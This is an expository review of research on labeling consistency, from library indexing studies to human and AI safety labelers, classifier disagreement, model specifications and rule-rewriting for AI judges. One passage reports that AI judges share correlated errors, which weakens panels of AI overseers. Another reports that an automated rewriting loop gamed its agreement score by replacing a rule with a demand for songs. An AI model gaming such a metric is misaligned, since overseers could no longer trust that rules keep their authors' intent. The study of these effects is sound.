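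An optional list of terms can still help people who would otherwise have to think of their own. Korotkin and Oliver (1964; results also reported by NIST) had five psychologists and five other people index 30 psychology abstracts, first without a list of suggested descriptors and then with one. Consistency rose from 39.0% to 53.0% among the psychologists and from 36.4% to 54.0% among the others, so knowing the subject made almost no difference. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the list came second.

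In a later experiment, the suggestions came from HIVE, a program that searches several controlled vocabularies for terms that might suit a document. For *The HIVE Impact*, White, Willis and Greenberg (2012) recruited 31 librarians, programmers and other information professionals at workshops. The participants first made up their own keywords for scientific records, then marked the terms HIVE proposed as relevant or not.

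*HIVEing* (White, Willis and Greenberg, 2014) reports that consistency increased by 25% on Hooper's measure and 22% on Rolling's. These are probably proportional increases, not percentage points. For example, a rise from 20% to 25% on Hooper's measure is a proportional increase of 25%, and is equivalent to a 20% increase on Rolling's. By contrast, a rise of 25 percentage points on Hooper's measure, from 20% to 45%, would have added more than 25 points on Rolling's. If the reported increases are proportional, the gain was modest unless the participants were unusually consistent to begin with.

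The experiment changed two things at once by giving participants with HIVE both a controlled vocabulary and a set of suggestions. Much of the improvement may have come from participants not having to invent words, as Furnas's study of spontaneous naming would predict. They still had to choose between vocabularies and deal with words that had several meanings. They also saw suggestions from the same program, so if it proposed a wrong term and everyone accepted it, their consistency would rise.

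### Adding relations and definitions

To librarians, a thesaurus is a controlled vocabulary that shows how its terms are related. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva built their three versions of one vocabulary to test whether this extra information made indexers more consistent. The simplest version was a list of 1,436 descriptors, plus 1,019 other terms that each pointed to the descriptor to use instead. The standard thesaurus added broader, narrower and related terms. The fullest version also gave every descriptor a scope note.

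Fifty-four library science students and nine professionals indexed the abstracts of the same three articles. Each person used only one version, which was new to them. The table gives their average scores on Hooper's measure.

| Indexers | Plain list | Standard thesaurus | Thesaurus with scope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-year students | 29.5% | 29.6% | 25.9% |
| Fourth-year students | 39.5% | 23.7% | 34.1% |
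| Fifth-year students | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| Professionals | 55.7% | 31.3% | 23.7% |

The professionals who had definitions agreed less than half as often as those with the plain list. But about three quarters of that drop also occurred with the standard thesaurus, which had relations between terms but no definitions. The students' average also fell, from 34.2% with the plain list to 26.5% with the standard thesaurus, but it was 31.9% with scope notes. The relations are therefore more likely than the definitions to have lowered agreement. They resemble Slamecka and Jacoby's suggestive aid, because an indexer who looks up one term finds several others nearby.

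The professionals' scores could easily have been different, however, because only three professionals used each version. Each score in the bottom row averages three pairs of people over three abstracts, and one unusual indexer would affect two of the three pairs. Individual pairs' scores also varied widely between abstracts. Two second-year students using the plain list scored 0% on the first abstract, 100% on the second and 33% on the third.

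The scoring was also generous. It gave half a point for near matches and counted "scientific journals" and "scientific publications" as a full match. In one example, the two indexers assigned three and four terms, with one exact match and one half match. This gives 27% agreement, compared with 17% if only the exact match counts. Some figures differ slightly between the article's tables and its text. The largest difference is in the students' average with the standard thesaurus, given as both 26.5% and 29.2%. The higher figure would halve the apparent benefit of scope notes for students but wouldn't change the order of the three versions.

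Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva offer two explanations for the professionals' low score with scope notes. The professionals may not have been used to such a tool, or the notes may have led them to choose terms by the definitions instead of by ideas they already had. One note shows how a definition can create doubt. It defines "access to information" as the ease of reaching and using a service or facility. Without the note, an indexer with an article on freedom-of-information law would probably not have hesitated to use the term. The note suggests that the term is about something else, such as opening hours, but the thesaurus places it under "right to information" and "law", so one indexer may follow the note and another the hierarchy.

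Hudon tested definitions in a more controlled way in the 1990s and reported the results in *The Usefulness of Standardized Definitions in Thesauri*. Hudon (2016) recalls in *Indexing Languages and Subject Representation* that the test vocabulary had 367 descriptors from a Canadian thesaurus on adult literacy, a subject with many ambiguous terms. Hudon wrote a definition for each descriptor from a fixed template covering, for example, the purpose, means and origin of what the term named. Novice indexers received one of three versions of the vocabulary at random. The first had relations between terms but no definitions, the second had both, and the third had definitions but left out the links between associated terms.

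Hudon expected that indexers with a precise definition wouldn't need associative links to decide whether a term fitted. According to Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva, 25 novices indexed 12 abstracts, and those with definitions and full relations were no more consistent overall than those with relations alone. They did better on the main descriptor for seven of the 12 abstracts, and the group without associative links did better than the relations-only group on eight. These results are weak, because even if definitions had no effect, a given group would beat the other on at least seven of 12 abstracts 39% of the time, and on at least eight 19% of the time.

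Accounts of the third version conflict. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva report that its users were at least as consistent overall as those with the standard thesaurus. Hudon recalled in 2016 that indexers without the relations were significantly less consistent. They assigned fewer terms, as Hudon had hoped, but chose different ones. If Hudon's recollection is right, relations between terms can help novices understand an unfamiliar field, even though they seem to have distracted the Spanish indexers. Neither account supports the idea that definitions alone produce agreement.

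Definitions may have had little effect because much disagreement between indexers isn't about what terms mean, as Funk and Reid's figures for place names suggested. Definitions are also less specific than rulings. A ruling that freedom-of-information law belongs under "access to information" would settle that case for every indexer who read it, while a definition of the term leaves each indexer to work out whether the law fits. Human indexers also have limited time to study hundreds of definitions, though this may matter less for an AI model that can reread a long specification for every case.

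### Training and the number of categories

Training can settle difficult cases that the written instructions don't cover, because people can ask about them and all hear the same answer. The broadest evidence on its effects comes from *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011), which combined 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies in which people annotated language. The tasks included deciding which sense of a word a writer had meant, transcribing speech sounds, and marking stress and intonation. Raw agreement averaged 81% and ranged from 13% to 100%.

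Bayerl and Paul counted training as intensive if it lasted at least two days or if the researchers described it as thorough, and as light if it lasted a day or less.

| Training | All studies | Speech sounds | Stress and intonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 86% | 78% | 93% |
| Light | 75% | 67% | 83% |
| None | 70% | 26% | 83% |

A short introduction did not improve agreement on stress and intonation compared with no training. Training made no significant difference to agreement on word senses, but only four results in that field came from annotators with a known amount of training.

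Training probably explains only part of the 16-point gap between intensive training and none, because the gap comes from comparing different projects. Only five studies reported intensive training. Studies of the limits of human agreement, which often used untrained people on purpose, averaged 74% agreement. Projects that produced data for software averaged 86%, but Bayerl and Paul note that researchers generally consider anything under 80% too low for that purpose and don't report it. A team aiming for 80% may keep training its annotators until they reach it. The benefits of training can also fade, so Bayerl and Paul recommend retraining people at regular intervals.

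In all three fields, annotators agreed less when they had more categories to choose from, although the number of categories explained only about 8% of the variation in agreement. (The article's text gives a coefficient of −0.28 for the number of categories and −0.09 for the number of annotators. Its table swaps them, but the sample sizes fit the text.) A longer list is harder to remember and usually requires finer distinctions. Bayerl and Paul cite a review by Navigli, which put the upper limit for agreement on word senses at 90% with coarse distinctions and between 67% and 80% with fine ones.

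Some of this decline occurs because indexers are less likely to agree by chance when the list is longer. But merging categories also removes real disputes, such as the one over the toy pistol. However, an operator who merged violent and non-violent crime could no longer treat them differently.

### Agreement from shared habits

In Bayerl and Paul's data, expertise had less effect on agreement than training did. Groups of experts and groups of novices both averaged 81%, though on word senses experts averaged 88% and novices 73%. In the studies of stress and intonation, all-expert and all-novice groups each averaged 87%, but mixed groups averaged 78%. In a group of two experts and two novices, four of the six pairs are mixed. If the other two pairs agreed 87% of the time, the mixed pairs would have to agree about 74% of the time for the group to average 78%.

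The experts and the novices therefore each seem to have judged consistently, but in different ways. Bayerl and Paul suggest that experts rely on assumptions from earlier work that aren't in the instructions. They also think a novice's answer may sometimes be just as valid, so a high agreement score within either group doesn't establish which group is right.

Such habits could also explain why the Spanish professionals agreed so well when they had only a plain list. If people in similar jobs have learned to use "access to information" in the same way, they will agree until they are given a definition that differs from their usage. The definition might then lower their agreement even while moving some of them closer to the meaning its author intended. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva compared the indexers only with each other, so their scores can't show whether this happened.

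For Kedar's *Factors Influencing Subject Cataloging of Monographs*, three experienced indexers agreed on one correct record for each of 50 Hebrew non-fiction books. Kedar compared these records with those made by sixteen students who had taken a one-semester course, and with the Israeli Center for Libraries' existing records for the same books. By the stricter of two formulas, the students' records were 33% consistent with the agreed ones, and the center's were 47% consistent.

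The most common mistake by both the students and the center was adding terms for subjects that took up less than a fifth of the book. This accounted for 45% of the students' mistakes and 57% of the center's. Whenever a student and the center added the same minor subject, they would have agreed with each other but both been wrong by the panel's standard. Kedar recommended that the center publish a written indexing policy. Better definitions of the subjects would not prevent this mistake, but a rule excluding any subject that covers less than a fifth of a book would, because an indexer could check it by counting pages.

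## Safety categories applied by people and by AI models

Safety labelers rarely have a simple measure, such as a page count, to settle a doubtful case. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) measured how well four people with close knowledge of their subject agreed on whether a chatbot's answers were harmful.

Kim and colleagues at Microsoft drew up 12 categories of harm to disabled people after workshops with more than 100 disabled participants. The categories include dangerous physical advice, pity, and erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters). The team wrote 175 prompts, such as a question about how a blind person can cook an egg, and collected answers from three chatbots. All four labelers had experience of disability.

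Each labeler first rated how harmful every prompt was on a scale from 1 to 5, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.63. Two of the four labelers then judged whether each of the 525 answers was harmful or safe. Agreement on the answers (kappa) averaged only 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72, and the labelers gave opposite verdicts on 143 answers (27.2%). The published harm rates imply that both labelers called 67 answers harmful and both called 315 safe. When one labeler called an answer harmful, the other therefore agreed 48% of the time (positive agreement).

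The labelers' ratings of the prompts help explain the difference. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. Like the two park keepers who agree on which things are most like vehicles, they could agree on the order and still draw the line in different places. Alpha counts close ratings as partial agreement, but a choice between harmful and safe allows only full agreement or disagreement.

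Kappa was lowest for answers to the prompts about pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18), and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. The low figures are rough, because each comes from about 30 answers. The contrast still makes sense, because telling a blind person to touch a hot pan is clearly dangerous, while disabled people themselves disagree about when sympathy becomes pity. Each labeler also gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own disability, so some of the disagreement probably reflects differences in experience that no definition would remove. A fifth person settled the 143 disputes, calling 57 answers harmful and 86 safe, but someone else might have divided them differently.

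### How the choice of cases changes the score

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) looked for hard cases. They trained three copies of a classifier on part of WildGuardMix, an existing collection of safe and harmful prompts. They then kept other prompts from the collection that the three copies rated, on average, 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Six students practised on 30 shared prompts, then wrote down what each user seemed to want and rated the harm on a four-point scale. Of the prompts, 225 received labels from more than one student. When the researchers reduced the scale to harmful or safe, agreement between students, measured by kappa, was 0.55.

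The prompts chosen for difficulty produced more agreement than the answers in *DisaBench*, but they were difficult for a classifier and not necessarily for a person. The original dataset marked 70% of them as adversarial, meaning they were worded to mislead. One prompt is addressed to a sharpshooter called Raven in a lawless future but turns out to be a request for video game tips. A student who read to the end could label it completely safe. Students could also reject prompts that were too ambiguous to label, and the researchers removed 11.4% of the annotations, mostly for reasons of this kind. This will have excluded some of the most likely disagreements.

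How often two labelers agree depends on the mix of clear and borderline cases. Suppose they agree on 98% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones, and each calls half of all cases harmful.

| Share of cases that are borderline | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.35 |

The labelers and their instructions are the same in every row, so labelers with a low kappa on a hard test may still agree about most of a day's ordinary messages. A company can therefore also improve its published score by testing its labelers on easier material.

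Ferrao and colleagues found that students gave 27.5% of their prompts the opposite label from the one in WildGuardMix. When they trained a classifier on the students' labels instead of the original ones, its F1 score, a measure of positive agreement with a test's answer key, rose from 0.800 to 0.811. The new labels seem a little better, but the small gain suggests that many of the original labels the students changed were debatable rather than plainly wrong.

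### Inferring each labeler's rule

Agreement scores don't show why labelers disagree, and people often can't explain their own decisions accurately. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to work out the reasons from the labels alone. Their Annotator Policy Models are small sets of rules, one set for each labeler, and they build them in four steps:

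1. A language model goes through the texts and lists what might matter to safety, such as ammunition. The researchers merge similar items, which left 483 concepts for one dataset.
2. Software marks which concepts appear in each text. It records that a weapon is mentioned, for example, but not whether the mention is harmful.
3. A program looks for combinations of concepts that reproduce one labeler's decisions. If a text matches any combination, the program predicts "unsafe", and otherwise it predicts "safe".
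4. The researchers compare the rules for two labelers, or for one labeler and a group of experts. A combination that appears in only one set points to a possible difference in how they judge.

Oesterling and colleagues first told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The rules inferred from their labels correctly showed this difference. In a harder test, five ordinary language models labeled texts about drugs and weapons, and the rules predicted between 71% and 83% of their labels. Pairs of these models disagreed on only 10% to 20% of the texts. Because the rules got at least as many labels wrong as the models disagreed on, some apparent differences between labelers may be artifacts of how the rules were fitted. The researchers also edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts a rule relied on. The labeler's new answer matched the rule's prediction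 in most cases, which is better evidence that the rules capture real reasons.

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to people, using a dataset called DICES. It contains 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people and labeled separately by safety experts. The labelers had to judge only the chatbot's replies. The inferred rules pointed to three kinds of disagreement.

Some labelers misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe when the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot had replied well. The instructions already covered this, so these labelers needed training rather than a better definition.

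Other labelers objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered both kinds of reply safe. The policy didn't clearly address either one, but adding a sentence about each could settle the question.

The third kind was a difference in values, which the researchers looked for by comparing demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot answered warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial labelers tended to call the answer unsafe, while older labelers were more likely to accept it.

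The rules don't identify these causes, so Oesterling and colleagues had to infer them by comparing each rule with the instructions. They concede that unclear wording is often hard to separate from differing values. The flat-Earth reply is a good example because it also changes the subject, which they had treated as a gap in the policy. A ruling that chatbots may change the subject would tell both age groups how to label the reply, though some of the younger labelers would still think it a bad ruling.

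### Reasons that the categories leave out

Labelers also consider things their instructions don't mention. For *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images, together with the prompts that produced them. Each person saw about 50 images and judged whether they were biased, sexually explicit or violent. Participants also left 5,372 optional comments.

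Many people commented on how an image made them feel. Red paint frightened some because it looked like blood. Others treated poor image quality as a kind of harm, though the instructions didn't mention quality. One person took a badly drawn face as a sign of pain, while another dismissed a distorted face in a different picture as harmless. People also judged the prompt when they were supposed to judge the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Some DICES labelers had similarly judged the user instead of the chatbot.

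Wang and colleagues asked labelers to rate how harmful each image was to themselves and, separately, how harmful it would be to other people. On a scale from 0 to 4, men's ratings averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women's averaged 0.98 and 1.21. If labelers are told to flag "harmful" images without being told who might be harmed, each must decide which kind of harm to judge. A policy author could remove that source of disagreement by adding a few words to specify who.

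Agreement was also slightly lower on images that drew comments about protecting people or about disgust and indecency. This result is weak because the language model that classified the comments was inaccurate. When the researchers checked it against human labels on other texts, only 31% of the texts it marked as concerning disgust or indecency did, and it missed 80% of those that did.

Even one labeler with a single set of values will not always give the same answer to the same question. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found that people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time when they repeated labeling tasks in four areas of language research. Their review of earlier work found that researchers rarely report this figure. As with the students who judged parachutes, making everyone equally strict would not remove this source of disagreement.

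### Classifiers with different lists

AI models now do much of this labeling. They don't get tired, but they disagree with one another too, as the five models labeling texts about drugs and weapons did. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) compared three small models built for safety checks: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. Five chatbots answered 346 harmful questions, with and without documents to consult, and the three models judged the answers.

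Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed with a kappa of 0.66, and the other two pairs scored 0.47 and 0.48. Based on these scores and the share of answers each model flagged, the pairs agreed on roughly 84% to 90% of all answers. Positive agreement was lower, at about 72% for Llama Guard and WildGuard and 55% to 57% for the other pairs.

The three models flagged similar shares of answers overall, but not on the same subjects:

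| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma would let through almost every answer about fraud, so it could not replace either of the others, though an operator who looked only at the bottom row might think it could. It checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and none of these names suggests fraud. Llama Guard uses the MLCommons list, which includes non-violent crimes, and WildGuard has a category for malicious uses that covers fraud and cyberattacks. Most of the disagreement about fraud therefore probably comes from differences between the lists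 rather than different readings of the same name.

The assault results are harder to explain this way. Llama Guard flagged only about a third as many answers about assault as the other two did, even though its list includes violent crimes. It may have learned to count fewer kinds of answers as helping with a violent crime.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser called an answer unsafe if at least two of the three models flagged it. A missing category distorts majority votes like this, which are a common way to settle disagreements. Since ShieldGemma hardly ever flagged fraud, an answer about fraud usually counted as unsafe only if both other models flagged it. An answer about assault could count as unsafe without Llama Guard's vote.

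### Principles that point in different directions

Many developers train chatbots by showing a labeler two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They may also write principles to guide this choice, such as "don't help with illegal activities". *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measures how much freedom such principles leave the labeler, and calls this freedom "discretion", a term borrowed from law.

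A labeler who uses a set of principles to choose between two answers can face three situations. If at least one principle favors an answer and none opposes it, the principles agree and the labeler has nothing to decide. If principles favor different answers, the labeler must choose between them. For example, "take an aspirin" may be the more helpful reply to a patient, while "see a doctor" better follows a principle about referring people to experts. If no principle favors either answer, the labeler can choose for any reason.

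Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles, which an earlier project had gathered from the public, to two published datasets of human choices between pairs of answers. GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favored. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. When they agreed, the human labelers picked the answer the principles disfavored 28.9% of the time in one dataset. In the other, they did so between 14% and 20% of the time, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or the answer as a whole.

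The labelers had not been working from these 21 principles, so they may have had good reasons for these choices that the list omits. GPT-4o may also have misread some of the principles. Buyl and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the choices arbitrary. As a labeler, GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but the consensus consisted of its own readings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 7% to 9% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 8% to 16%.

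The study is more convincing about why adding principles won't remove discretion. A new principle guides labelers on pairs the old ones didn't cover, but it can also contradict an old one. More specific principles contradict each other less, but fewer of them apply to any given pair. An author can avoid this tradeoff only by also ranking the principles or deciding particular conflicts. Without a ranking, labelers supply their own. In the first dataset, people gave high priority to rejecting cruelty and conspiracy theories and low priority to being helpful. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each ranked more than a third of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human labelers.

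### Stress-testing a full specification

A company's full specification is far more detailed than a list of 21 principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, combines principles with specific rules and worked examples. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases that even a document like this doesn't settle.

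The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve the company's costs. The chatbot can't fully follow that instruction and also be careful about the facts. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests, and Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favored each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

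Models from different companies might diverge simply because their makers want different things, so Zhang and colleagues also examined five OpenAI models, which are all trained to follow the same specification. They gave the complete April 2025 version of that specification to three models from different companies (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and asked them whether the OpenAI models' answers complied with it.

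By majority vote, all five OpenAI models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of the requests where their answers had differed most. If a specification allows a good answer, five very different attempts should be more likely to include one than five similar attempts. Zhang and colleagues therefore interpret the higher failure rate as a sign that parts of the specification conflict. Those requests may also have been harder to answer well, but the researchers found conflicts when they read examples. For example, a rule to assume that users have good intentions can require an answer that a safety rule forbids.

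The three judges often disagreed about compliance. Over 5,000 answers, Claude found problems with 48%, o3 with 36% and Gemini with 37%. Pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, and a version of kappa for more than two readers came to 0.42. The researchers read the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations, not oversights. They give three examples:

| Request | Chatbot's answer | Why the judges disagreed |
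|---|---|---|
| A science curriculum for home schooling without evolution or climate change | Supplied it | o3 saw no false statements, but Claude thought that leaving out established theories breached the rule on factual accuracy |
| A bank's method for deciding on loans | Gave a simplified educational example | Claude accepted it, but o3 wanted a disclaimer about financial advice |
| A great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust, rewritten in slang and emojis | Declined | Gemini thought the chatbot could push back in the user's interest, but Claude thought users may have their own material rewritten |

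Claude was stricter than o3 about the curriculum and more lenient about the loan. The judges therefore differed in more than overall strictness, and adjusting one threshold for each model would not make them agree. OpenAI might bring them into agreement by specifying whether omitting a theory counts as inaccuracy and whether educational examples need a disclaimer. For the third case, it would have to decide which of two principles comes first.

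These figures show that capable readers of a long specification with examples can still disagree on hard cases about as much as the people in many labeling studies. They don't measure how often models would disagree about ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to be difficult and deliberately included many on which the answers diverged.

### When models agree for other reasons

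Agreement between models is harder to interpret than disagreement. If two models have learned from similar training material that educational examples never need a disclaimer, they will agree about the loan answer whatever the specification requires, and their agreement won't show whether the specification's wording is clear. Bayerl and Paul suspected that human experts, too, may share assumptions that aren't in the instructions.

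Models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as models improved, and warned that this would weaken panels of AI judges. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82.

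The amount of excess agreement a researcher finds between models depends on how much agreement they would expect from independent models. Some questions are hard for everyone, so even models with nothing in common would often fail on the same ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline or a different set of models and questions.

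None of these four studies tested safety categories, but shared errors would matter there because they can make judges agree more while making their majority vote less accurate. Suppose three judges each misread 20% of cases that have a right answer. If their errors are independent, any two of them agree 68% of the time, and a majority vote is wrong on about 10% of cases. If they all make the same errors, they agree every time, but the vote is wrong on 20% of cases.

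The work on discretion is weak evidence that this happens with principles too. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally ranked the 21 principles similarly, but their rankings differed considerably from those of the human labelers. Someone who consulted only the models might conclude that the principles imply a clear order of priority, when the order may have come from the models' training. To find out how much the text contributes, researchers have to change the wording while keeping the models the same, as groups at Cisco and Princeton have done.

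## Trials of rewritten rules, interpretive instructions and precedents for AI

Researchers have tried three ways to reduce disagreement between models about what a rule means: rewriting the rule, telling the models how to interpret it, and showing them how people decided similar cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) first measures how much models disagree without any of these aids.

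### Fifty-six rules and five models

He et al., most of them at Princeton University, took 56 rules from a list Anthropic published in 2023 to guide its Claude models. The original rules were for choosing between two answers. The researchers rewrote each one as a requirement for a single answer, such as "Your response must not be threatening or aggressive." Five open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta then judged whether the chatbot's answer in each of 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations complied with each rule. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection.

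For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This happened most often, in 94% of conversations, with a rule that an answer must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The judgments on this rule had an average entropy of 0.81. Five models judging at random, with equal odds of either verdict, would also disagree in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.83.

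The models probably weren't guessing. Most chatbot users ask about something other than equality, such as how to fix a spreadsheet. A strict reader would say that an answer about spreadsheets recognizes no right to equality and so breaks the rule, while a lenient reader would say that nothing in it violates equality. If the models differed in this way, adding one sentence to the rule on how to judge answers about other subjects could settle the question. The panel disagreed in only 21% of conversations over a rule to respect freedom of thought, expression and religion, which an answer about spreadsheets more plainly satisfies.

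### Telling models how to read a rule

Courts have the same trouble with statutes, and lawyers have collected rules of thumb, called canons, for interpreting them. He and colleagues adapted twelve interpretive strategies for AI models from a handbook of canons by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. The "narrow" strategy is to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. The "broad" strategy is to consider what a reasonable author of the rule wanted to achieve. The other ten are more specific. For example, "negative implication" means treating a list in a rule as complete, so anything missing from it falls outside the rule. "Surplus meaning" means assuming that every word adds something, and "harmonization" means looking for a reading that makes the parts of a rule compatible.

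He and colleagues chose the five rules on which the panel had disagreed most. The five models judged 5,000 conversations under each rule, first without a strategy and then with each of the twelve. The table gives the average entropy of their judgments.

| What the rule requires | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (negative implication) |
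| Desiring only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) |
| Preferring human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (negative implication) |
| Assuming little about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (broad or harmonization) |
| Showing caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (harmonization) |

Most strategies helped, but none worked best for every rule. Surplus meaning was the most effective across all five rules, lowering the average entropy from 0.67 to 0.52. An author who picked the best strategy for each rule could lower it to 0.47, but would have to test all twelve strategies to find the best one. Even at 0.47, the panel would still be divided in many conversations.

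A strategy can also create disagreement where there was none. He and colleagues compared how much each strategy lowered entropy in conversations that had divided the panel with how much it raised entropy in conversations where the panel had been unanimous. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only the surplus meaning strategy lowered entropy more than it raised it.

When the narrow and broad strategies led a model to opposite verdicts, its verdict without any strategy usually matched the broad one. The strength of this tendency varied between models and between rules. On a rule against toxicity, racism and other harms, most of the models leaned toward the narrow reading instead. A developer who switches to a different model may therefore change how a rule works without editing it.

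### Rewriting a rule until the readings match

He and colleagues also tried to improve the rules themselves. They defined the best set of rules, *C*, as the one that minimizes this quantity:

max *D*(*s*) + *λ*Ω(*C*)

Here *D*(*s*) is the entropy of reasonable readers' judgments on a case *s*, and "max" selects the case that divides them most. Ω(*C*) penalizes undesirable features, such as excessive length or a large departure from the original text, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight. Because nobody can check every possible case, the researchers used the average entropy over a sample of hard cases.

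For this test they replaced the five models with one, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each case once under each of the twelve strategies. They treated the results as the judgments of twelve readers. They then chose the five rules on which these readers disagreed most and tried two ways of rewriting those rules.

The simpler method is a loop:

1. A smaller model sees the rule and three conversations that divided the twelve readers.
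2. It proposes ten new versions of the rule.
3. The twelve readers apply each version to a set of hard conversations, and the version with the lowest average entropy survives.
4. The process repeats for up to ten rounds, but stops early if a round lowers the entropy by less than 0.01.

The other method uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of what scores highly. Agreement among the twelve readers counts for 80% of the score and similarity to the original wording for 20%. If a rule has an entropy of 0.95 on the hard cases, leaving it unchanged would score 0.24 (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1). A rewrite that cut the entropy to 0.1 while staying 70% similar would score 0.86.

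He and colleagues tested the rewrites on 5,000 conversations they had not used to produce them. For each rule, the table shows the lowest-entropy rewrite among those that most human checkers thought kept the rule's meaning.

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Rewritten wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
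| Privacy, reputation and property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | "respect" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

With twelve readers, the average would be 0.413 if one reader dissented in every conversation, and 0.033 if one dissented in about 8% of conversations and none did in the rest.

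These improvements are large, but they come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B, applying twelve strategies, and the rules that divide different models are not always the ones that divide one model's readings. The rule on equality caused the most disagreement among the panel of five models, but it was the most stable of all 56 when Qwen2.5-32B applied the twelve strategies. The researchers rewrote the rules on torture and on freedom of thought because the twelve strategies produced different readings of them, but these rules were among those on which the five models agreed most. So the test doesn't show that the new wording would make different models agree more.

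Some of the rewrites also changed what the rules require. One original rule asked for answers that "discourage and oppose" torture, but its rewrite only forbids approval. An answer about spreadsheets clearly satisfies the rewrite, though it does nothing to discourage or oppose torture. Another run of the same method made the rule stricter, requiring an answer to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture, which the spreadsheet answer would also fail to do. Seven people checked whether the rewrites had substantially changed the original meaning. All seven judged that the stricter version had not, and most said the same of the version that only forbids approval.

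The loop without reinforcement learning replaced the rule on long-term risks with a demand that every answer include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Six of the seven checkers said that the meaning had changed, and the seventh was unsure. Readers would easily agree on whether an answer follows the new rule, because hardly any answer contains such a song. He and colleagues concluded that people need to review rewritten rules, and acknowledged that their method doesn't guarantee that a rule will keep its author's intent.

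### A three-hundred-line specification

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tried adding rulings rather than rewording a sentence. They wrote a long specification, which they call a constitution, for each category at Cisco AI Defense, which makes filters for AI systems. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines. A reader should flag a conversation only if it unambiguously contains a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behavior, such as a threat or a sustained campaign. Other sections give exclusions, boundaries with neighboring categories, worked examples and rulings on cases that previously caused disagreement.

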